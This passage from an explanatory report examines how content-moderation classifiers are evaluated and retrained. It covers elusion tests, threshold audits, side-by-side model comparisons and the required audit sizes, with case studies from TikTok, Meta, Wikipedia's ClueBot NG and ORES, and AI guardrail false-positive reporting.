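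A random, blindly labelled test set avoids this bias, but it goes out of date. It won't contain new slang, and a policy change can make its labels wrong. Repeated use also makes it less reliable. If a team tests 20 models on a set with 400 violations, and each has a true recall of 72%, the best will score about 76% by chance if the models' errors are independent. Ahmadia and colleagues make the same point about legal review, where teams that have used a control set to guide training commonly draw a new random sample for the final check.

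A fixed test set is still useful for checking that known mistakes haven't returned. The team can relabel it when the policy changes and measure current recall separately, on recent audits kept out of training.

### The same check in law and banking

In American lawsuits, each side has to search its files for documents that the other side has requested. Large cases involve millions of documents, so lawyers use keywords or classifiers to decide which ones to read. The documents that the search excludes are the null set, and elusion is the share of them that are relevant. An elusion test estimates that share by checking a random sample of the null set.

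In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a drug company objected to the cost of running such a test after a keyword search but offered no evidence of that cost. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the test reasonable and in proportion to the case.

The plaintiffs had asked for a sample with a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* gives the required sample size as 2,399 documents and describes "an odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) calls such margins misleading and would prefer that lawyers state the sample size instead. In the running example, a sample of 2,400 unflagged posts would contain about seven misses, which is compatible with recall anywhere from 55% to 86%.

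Low elusion is easily mistaken for high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues, some of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, give an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Lawyers sample 1,500 documents from the null set and find ten relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. Recall is only about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%, because the null set is so large that 0.67% of it is thousands of documents.

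ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that an elusion sample can also overestimate recall because reviewers make mistakes. If moderators wrongly clear 5% of flagged violations, 360 more violations stay up. An audit of unflagged posts won't find them because they were flagged.

The same Illinois court addressed this problem in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Its order required a lawyer who knew the case to judge 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that software had excluded from review. The lawyer saw them mixed, with no sign of where each came from or how anyone had marked it. The order treated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were important or only repeated what other documents said.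 A platform could use the same design, but it would need far more than 2,000 unflagged posts.

Banks run a narrower test on software that looks for money laundering. In below-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of transactions just under the threshold for an alert. Abrigo, a banking-software company, gives the example of a rule that flags wire transfers of $50,000 or more. If investigators keep finding suspicious transactions below the threshold, the bank should lower it, according to Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software. OCC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2021) announced a joint statement by American regulators on such systems. The statement describes periodic testing of thresholds as part of managing the systems' risks, according to Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*.

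This kind of sample is good for choosing a threshold. If moderators reviewed 300 posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.5, they would find about 90 violations, and the team could decide whether catching more violations would justify the extra false flags. But the team would learn nothing from the sample about the 1,900 violations with lower scores.

### Running the old and new models side by side

A comparison of this month's model with last month's can go wrong because the posts have changed. Running both models on the same posts avoids that problem. A release could follow these steps:

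1. Before seeing any results, set the limits that the new model must meet. For example, it must catch at least as many violations as the old one, with at least 90% precision, and recall must not fall by more than five points for any language or type of harm.
2. Run both models on live posts, but let only the old one act. Choose the new model's threshold so that both flag about the same number of posts.
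3. Take a random sample of the posts on which the models differ, mix in some on which they agree, and have reviewers judge them without seeing either model's decision.
4. Report the results separately for each language and type of harm.
5. If the new model meets the limits, let it act on a small share of posts, then on all of them. Keep the old model running in the background.
6. Return to the old model if audited recall falls below the limit.

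Posts on which the two models agree don't affect the difference in recall, so reviewers can concentrate on the posts where they disagree. Suppose each model flags 8,000 posts and 7,200 of those are the same, which leaves 800 that only the old model flags and 800 that only the new one flags. Reviewers judge 400 from each group and find that 30% of the posts only the old model flagged break the rule, compared with 60% of those only the new one flagged. Scaled up to all 800 in each group, the new model would miss 240 violations that the old one catches and catch 480 that the old one misses. Recall would rise from 72% to 74.4%, and precision from 90% to 93%. The margin of error on the net gain of 240 violations is about 40.

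The new model could catch more violations overall and still do much worse in one language. Suppose a language has 500 violations a month, and the old model catches 350 of them while the new one catches 290. Recall in that language falls from 70% to 58%, even though the new model catches 240 more violations across the platform. A random sample would include few posts in a small language, so the team should sample that language more heavily and correct for the oversampling when calculating the platform total.

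With many separate results, some will look bad by chance. If a team checks 20 languages for five types of harm, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the retrained model will look worse in about five of the 100 results even if it is as good as the old one. The team should review more posts in those groups before rejecting the retrained model.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers look again at items where their blind judgment conflicts with the original classification, and log any change of mind. The second look catches careless errors but could reintroduce anchoring. A platform could instead send these items to another blind reviewer.

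### How many reviews it takes to notice a change

Suppose the team compares a random audit of unflagged posts from before the release with one from after it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of unflagged posts that break the rule. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each audit needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

posts. The table applies this to the running example, where recall starts at 72%.

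| Recall falls to | Misses per month | Posts in each audit |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,800 | 15,000 |
| 62% | 3,800 | 51,000 |
| 67% | 3,300 | 190,000 |
| 71% | 2,900 | 4.4 million |

Detecting a one-point fall would require more posts than the platform receives, according to the formula. Side-by-side testing could detect that fall with about 250 reviews from each of the two groups of 800 disputed posts.

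Random audits are still necessary because side-by-side testing can't reveal violations that both models miss. If a new insult spreads and neither model detects it, they agree on every post that contains it.

Larger audits are becoming affordable. Pinterest uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, at about 5% of the cost of human labels. This typically lets Pinterest detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the average prevalence of content that violates a policy from one week to the next. People check a random sample of the labels, and the labeller is separate from the models that enforce the rules. Using the same model for both would hide any errors it made in both roles.

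A smaller platform can set a simple trigger for returning to the old model, such as 41 or more violations in an audit of 9,920 posts. If a long series of audits has shown that 28 is normal, a count that high would occur by chance only about once in 80 audits. The count would reach 41 about nine times in ten if recall fell to 50%, but only one time in three if recall fell to 62%, so the trigger protects mainly against large failures.

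The platform doesn't have to wait a month for the result, because the precision of an audit depends mostly on how many posts people review and hardly at all on how many the platform receives. The team can draw all 9,920 posts from the first week after the release. If the count of violations reaches 41, experts should recheck them immediately, since a few labelling mistakes could have raised the count that far. If they confirm the count, the team should restore the old model and its thresholds, then use the model version in the log to find posts that only the new model removed and have people review them.

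## What deployed systems show

A platform could measure what overrides contribute by training two versions of a classifier, only one of them with the overrides, and comparing both on random posts that reviewers had labelled blind. Operators rarely publish such a comparison. They tend to change the model, the reviewers and the thresholds at about the same time, then report an overall result such as the number of removals or the hours of labour saved. In a few cases, readers can still tell which change made the difference.

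### TikTok's automatic labels

TikTok used to rely entirely on people to measure how many problem videos were online and to label its training data, which could cost tens of millions of dollars a month. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that large models now do part of this labelling. The labels train smaller "governance models", which detect violations in live videos. Creators can appeal against the resulting penalties.

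The best labeller combines two models. The first, trained on one to five million human-labelled videos for each issue, estimates the probability of a violation. If the estimate isn't close to 0 or 1, a language-model agent takes over. It can look up precedents, read longer definitions of unclear rules and enlarge part of a frame. F1 on sexually suggestive content rose from 62% with the first model alone to 81% with both, and F1 on clickbait rose from 64% to 75%.

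For simple issues, TikTok accepts the model's label if the predicted probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. Otherwise a person also labels the video, and a second person settles any disagreement. For subjective issues, the model replaces one of the two annotators who used to label every video, and another person settles disagreements.

TikTok doesn't add a second model, which would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each model and each person mislabels 10% of videos, and people err independently of each other and of the models. If one model and two people vote on every video, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If two models and one person vote, and the second model repeats nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, the majority is wrong 9.2% of the time, only slightly better than a single model's 10%.

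**Labour savings.** The team looked for thresholds that let the model label as many videos as possible while keeping overall quality at least as high as that of human labelling. The system cut human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. Like the 20% cut in reviews from Facebook's CLARA, these figures measure labelling effort, not whether the governance models improved. The quality standard was also modest for suggestive content, where human labels had an F1 of only 0.73.

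The test conditions were easier than live traffic. About half of the videos in the test set for suggestive content broke the rule, compared with about 10% of the training data. The published precision and recall imply that the best labeller wrongly marked about 9% of harmless videos as violations. If 10% of videos broke the rule, fewer than half of its "violation" labels would be correct. The live system should do better because it sends uncertain videos to people, but the governance models learn from labels made at the natural rate of violations.

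Quality staff sample the automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels. The samples include videos that the model confidently labelled harmless, so staff can find harmful videos that the model missed, an error no creator would appeal.

Equal sampling may still check too few of the model's labels, because the model can repeat one mistake on every similar video. TikTok labels about 200,000 videos a day. If it accepted 27% of the labels automatically and checked 1% of those, it would check 540 a day. A mistake affecting one in 5,000 automatic labels would then produce about 11 wrong labels a day but appear in the checks only about once every nine days.

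Results also differed by language. The agent's F1 on suggestive content ranged from 72% to 79% across the five largest language groups. In the weakest group, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos, compared with 8.6% overall. TikTok has tried to reduce the gap by choosing precedents from all the regions it serves. Chen and colleagues say a broader audit is needed before TikTok accepts more labels automatically.

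When an appeal shows that a label was wrong, TikTok feeds the corrected label back into training. Chen and colleagues mention this in a single clause and don't test it separately. The closest experiment varied the number of ordinary human labels for suggestive content. Using all the labels instead of a fifth raised recall from 55% to 63% at 50% precision.

That result shows that more human labels helped, but appeal corrections are a different kind of data. They come from creators who objected to a penalty, so they include false positives but no missed violations. If creators in one language group appeal less often, the corrections will also help that group less.

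The first labelling model finds more violations than the current governance models at the same precision (65% compared with 57% for clickbait). Chen and colleagues infer that its labels would improve the governance models, but they don't report results for one retrained on those labels.

### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta is replacing human reviewers on a larger scale and has published less about the results. Language models had replaced about half of its human review requests by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to have them handle more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year.

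Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations, according to Dupré. Employees who complained of wrongful removals said the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports one employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale.

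Both accounts can be true. Suppose human reviewers judge 8,000 posts a month and get 400 of them (5%) wrong. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision would make 348 on the same posts. If its speed allows Meta to judge 16,000 posts, it would make 696. Total mistakes rise once the system handles about 15% more posts than the reviewers did.

An average can also hide a decline in accuracy in some languages. Suppose reviewers make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and AI reduces mistakes by 20% in the languages that account for nine tenths of reviews. Even if mistakes in the other languages rose by half, the overall number would still fall by 13%.

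In its statement, Meta doesn't define a mistake, describe the test posts or explain who decided the right answers. The standard can't have been ordinary reviewers' decisions, because the reviewers would then have scored perfectly. If Meta used experts who could see the AI's decision, anchoring would have made the AI look better.

The employees' accounts are weak evidence of how often mistakes occur, because the employees are unnamed and describe only the problems they encountered. The accounts are more direct evidence about staffing. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that describes teams losing half or two thirds of their staff. One employee repeatedly tried to raise an issue with a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone.

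Having fewer staff could affect the training data as well as the decisions. Employees said it had become harder for users to get a mistake corrected. If users give up on appealing, wrongful removals stay in the log as violations, and the reversal rate on appeals may fall while the system gets worse. Neither Meta's statement nor the employees' accounts cover how often the company reverses AI decisions or whether it trains on those reversals.

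There are also fewer human labels. If AI took over 90% of the 8,000 monthly reviews in the running example, people would review 800 posts. At the current rate, they would override about 80 flags instead of 800, and appeals would make up a larger share of the human corrections. A platform in this position has more need of random audits, because it can no longer rely on routine review to reveal new kinds of false flag.

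### Automation during the pandemic

Platforms had less time to plan when they turned to automation in 2020. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that many were rapidly adopting it one month into the COVID-19 pandemic. Their digital-rights organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued at the time that the process should be highly transparent.

Removals and successful appeals can change a great deal even if the classifier stays the same, so this period is not necessarily a natural experiment on human review. The table uses the classifier from the running example throughout, keeps the earlier appeal rates (20% of wrongful removals and 2% of correct ones), and assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

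| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every flag | 7,200 | 0 | 144 | 0% |
| No review, threshold 0.5 | 8,000 | 800 | 304 | 53% |
| No review, threshold lowered to 0.2 | 11,000 | 2,900 | 742 | 78% |
| No review, threshold raised to 0.8 | 7,000 | 350 | 203 | 34% |

Without reviewers, a platform might lower its removal threshold to avoid missing severe harm or raise it to avoid wrongful removals, so removals could rise on one platform and fall on another. If a smaller share of appeals later succeeded, the reason could be that reviewers had returned to work rather than that retraining had improved the classifier.

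With the threshold at 0.2 during such a period, most of the wrongful removals are posts that scored below 0.5 and that the classifier would normally have passed. Restoring the old threshold corrects those errors immediately. Training on the overrides as though the classifier had misjudged these posts would lower the scores of borderline posts, including some real violations.

### Appeals and disputes in the European Union

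Because the Digital Services Act doesn't define "accuracy", a platform can count a wrongful removal as correct unless the user appeals successfully. The law also lets users take disputes to independent out-of-court bodies. The reversal rate in these disputes understates accuracy instead, because the cases have usually passed through two stages of selection. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 removals, 10,000 of them wrong. Users appeal 2,000 of the wrongful removals and 1,800 of the correct ones, and the platform reverses 1,500 of the wrongful ones. That leaves 500 wrongful and 1,800 correct removals with failed appeals.

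If 40% of the authors with a good case and 5% of the others go on to the dispute body, it receives 290 cases. It should reverse 200 of them, or 69%, although only 10% of the original removals were wrong. The same platform could report 98.5% accuracy using the measure based on successful appeals.

To learn about classifiers from these figures, readers would need separate results for automated and human decisions, since a dispute may concern either. They would also need the model version behind each decision and the reason for each reversal. Even then, they couldn't isolate the effect of retraining by comparing two reports if the platform had also changed its rules or appeal process.

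### ClueBot NG

Volunteers run Wikipedia's moderation tools in public, which makes it easier to see what happens after someone reports a mistake. The bot ClueBot NG automatically undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, a neural network scores each edit, and the bot undoes edits that score above a threshold. The operators set a maximum false positive rate (the share of good edits the bot may undo), and software calculates the threshold from that rate.

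The operators once allowed a false positive rate of 0.25% and later lowered it to 0.1%. The table shows the effect of this change on a million edits, assuming 10% are vandalism, as a critic did during the bot's 2010 trial.

| False positive rate | Vandalism caught | Good edits undone | Share of the bot's reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 55,000 (55%) | 2,250 | 1 in 25 |
| 0.1% | 40,000 (40%) | 900 | 1 in 45 |

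The lower rate spares 1,350 good edits but leaves people to find 15,000 more acts of vandalism. Changing the rate does not require retraining, so a fall in complaints afterward would not show whether the bot had learned anything.

In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one user found the procedure for reporting a mistake daunting and suspected that most people wouldn't use it. The user added that most wrongly reverted editors were newcomers, who might leave without complaining. The developer replied that the false positive rate came from a random sample of edits that people had checked, so the number of reports didn't affect it.

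After the developer raised the threshold, the bot made no mistakes on the 963 good edits in the test set, and the developer estimated the new false positive rate at about 0.1%. The developer was right to use a random sample, but this one was too small to measure such a low rate. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 0.31%, with 95% confidence. Even at the old rate of 0.25%, the bot would make no mistakes on 963 good edits about 9% of the time.

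A report of a false positive doesn't automatically become a training label. According to Wikipedia's documentation, the bot's reporting system can send the edit to volunteer reviewers, who can add it to the dataset as constructive, add it as vandalism or leave it out. Other reports are marked as invalid or as software bugs.

This separation is useful because similar complaints can have different causes. In the 2010 trial, the bot undid one edit because it didn't recognise colour codes in the page's formatting, which the developer planned to fix in the software. In another case, the bot restored vandalism that an editor had just removed. The developer explained that the training data contained few or no edits that undid vandalism. More examples of such edits could fix the second problem, but for the first they would be a poor substitute for fixing the software.

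The maintainers think reports may help them improve the bot, but they ask volunteers who want to make a significant difference to label edits through the review interface instead. They hope to replace the original dataset with randomly sampled edits, and warn that training on edits that weren't randomly sampled severely hurts the bot's performance.

The bot's maintainers report one retraining that clearly helped. The software that prepared the training data had produced slightly different inputs from the software that ran the live bot. After fixing this mismatch and retraining, they found that the bot worked much better. The gain came from matching the inputs, and they report no comparison of the bot with and without the reported false positives in its training data.

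### ORES

ORES was a scoring service run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. It estimated the probability that an edit was damaging and left the decision to volunteers or bots they had programmed. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) describes ORES's training data as a mix of edits labelled by people and edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were not damaging.

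In 2016, Wikimedia staff discussed using volunteers' decisions to continually improve the scores produced by ORES. In Wikimedia's *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models* (2016), a participant recalled a developer's warning that these decisions weren't directly suitable for training because ORES had influenced them, which would create a feedback loop. The developers still wanted to store false positives, because they reveal trends in the errors and help developers decide what to fix next.

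After ORES launched on the Italian Wikipedia, volunteers began listing edits that it had wrongly scored as damaging. Within hours they noticed patterns and grouped the mistakes. One group contained corrections to forms of the verb "to have". The Italian word "ha" means "has", but ORES counted it as informal laughter, a common sign of vandalism in other languages. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words, kept "hahaha", and deployed a new model that was clearly better.

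This is the clearest case here of overrides improving a classifier. The developers learned from the volunteers' reports which input was wrong, and correcting it also helped with edits nobody had reported. If they had only added the reported edits to the training data, labeled as harmless, the model might have learned to ignore "ha" in those contexts while still misreading it elsewhere.

Complaints about ORES on the Spanish Wikipedia, by contrast, arose from how one bot used its scores. A volunteer's bot, PatruBOT, automatically undid edits that scored above a threshold, and confused editors asked the ORES developers why the service had rated their work poorly. Volunteers audited the bot's decisions and concluded that it made too many mistakes. An administrator blocked it, and another bot took over with a higher threshold. Retraining ORES on these complaints would have changed the scores for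 every tool that used them.

ORES also rated the quality of articles. After a year, a volunteer on the Basque Wikipedia noticed that the model gave too much weight to links that assign an article to a category. The developers removed those inputs and retrained the model. Its measured accuracy fell slightly, but editors reported that its ratings matched their own views better. A team that accepted an update only if the test score rose would have rejected this one. However, the editors knew about the change, so their impressions are weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

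**Bias against unregistered editors.** Soon after ORES launched, users reported that it was biased against people who edit without an account. The developers rescored the same edits as if anonymous or new editors had made them. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit, while another still separated good edits from damaging ones. The developers could correct this weakness in the model without relabelling any edits.

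ORES still showed some bias against anonymous editors. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) found that it flagged anonymous edits at about 20 times the rate of registered ones, well above the baseline. Assuming that established editors' work is harmless may have contributed, because it supplies many "not damaging" examples from one group. A newer model was significantly less biased, and the gap in AUROC between the groups fell from 0.043 to 0.017. The newer model differed from ORES in more than its labels, so the improvement can't be credited to volunteers' feedback.

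*ORES-Inspect* (2024) uses disagreements between ORES and Wikipedia editors to audit ORES. It compares ORES's predictions with what happened to 35.6 million edits made on the English Wikipedia in 2019. It finds edits that ORES predicted were damaging but nobody undid within a year, and edits that ORES predicted were fine but somebody undid. Volunteers label a selection of these to estimate how common each kind of error is for particular pages or editors.

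Disagreements between ORES and editors contain many more errors than a random sample, so volunteers can read fewer edits. They also judge the edits again instead of treating the original reverts as correct. But an edit that ORES passed and nobody undid doesn't appear as a disagreement, even if it was damaging. On little-read pages, an edit that survives for a year may have gone unnoticed.

### Over-blocking by AI safety classifiers

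Over-blocking occurs when a safety classifier stops a harmless prompt or answer. Netskope's *False Positive Reports* describes how the security company handles these mistakes by its AI guardrails. Customers' administrators submit the blocked text and suggest a different category. Netskope can accept the report, reject it, or decide that its detection engine needs improvement. These outcomes distinguish complaints from verified errors, but they don't show whether later versions block harmless text less often.

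Mozilla built a similar system for its developer wiki, which used Akismet, an outside spam filter. Mozilla's *Add a dashboard for training Akismet on blocked edits* describes a page where staff review blocked edits and send their decisions to Akismet for training. This could reduce false positives, but the wiki couldn't easily publish an edit after blocking it, so staff had to ask the author to resubmit it. Feedback may therefore help future users more than the person who was wrongly blocked.

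Both systems collect corrections to blocked items, but AI services may receive even fewer reports of harmful content they failed to block than social networks do. On a social network, other users can report a harmful post that the classifier missed. In a private conversation with an AI model, often nobody else sees a harmful answer, and the person who asked for it has little reason to complain. A guardrail trained mainly on user reports would therefore learn to block less without learning which harmful answers it should have blocked.

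Suppose a guardrail blocks 1,000 prompts, 200 of which are harmless, and users report 100 of those as wrongly blocked. Another 50 reports come from people who want the service to answer harmful prompts. If staff accept every report, a third of the new "harmless" labels are wrong. Careful review would remove those 50 mistakes.

Some tests of AI classifiers isolate part of the process. In 2022, OpenAI compared its three-stream selection with random sampling, and the security company Sangfor tested its method of balancing harmful and harmless examples. Neither test measured the effect of adding users' false-positive reports.

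### How the cases compare

The table also includes the card-fraud study and the Colombian cartoon case from earlier sections. The fraud study makes a direct comparison, which most of the moderation cases lack, but it used past payments instead of a live test. In the cartoon case, reusing a human decision caused clear harm, but the decision was reused through a match list instead of retraining.

| Result | Case | What changed | What was measured | What can be isolated |
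|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | ORES on the Italian Wikipedia | Developers corrected an input after volunteers grouped false positives | Clear improvement, according to the developers | The value of the reports for finding a fault, but not their value as training labels |
| Helped | Card-fraud detection | Researchers added a model trained on recent investigator feedback | Fraud on 38% of checked cards, compared with 24% | The effect of a separate feedback model, which learned from both confirmed and cleared alerts |
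| Harmed | Colombian police cartoon | Software reused one reviewer's mistaken decision | 210 successful appeals | The effect of one wrong list entry |
| Not isolated | TikTok | Models took over part of the labelling, and appeal corrections entered the training data | Label quality and labour savings of 27% to 85% | Nothing about appeal corrections |
| Not isolated | Meta | AI replaced many reviewers during layoffs | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, according to Meta | Nothing about retraining |
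| Not isolated | Pandemic moderation | Platforms relied more on automation | Removals and successful appeals | Nothing about retraining, because review and thresholds can produce the same changes |
| Not isolated | Digital Services Act reports and disputes | Models, rules and appeals can all change between reports | Reported accuracy and reversals of contested decisions | Nothing about retraining |
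| Not isolated | ClueBot NG | Volunteers could add reviewed reports to the dataset | Accuracy on random edits | The tradeoff between thresholds, but not the effect of the reports |
| Not isolated | ORES's successor | A new model replaced the old one | A smaller accuracy gap between anonymous and registered editors | The difference between the two models, but not its cause |
| Not isolated | Netskope and Mozilla | Staff reviewed reports or blocked items | The outcome of each review | Nothing about later accuracy |
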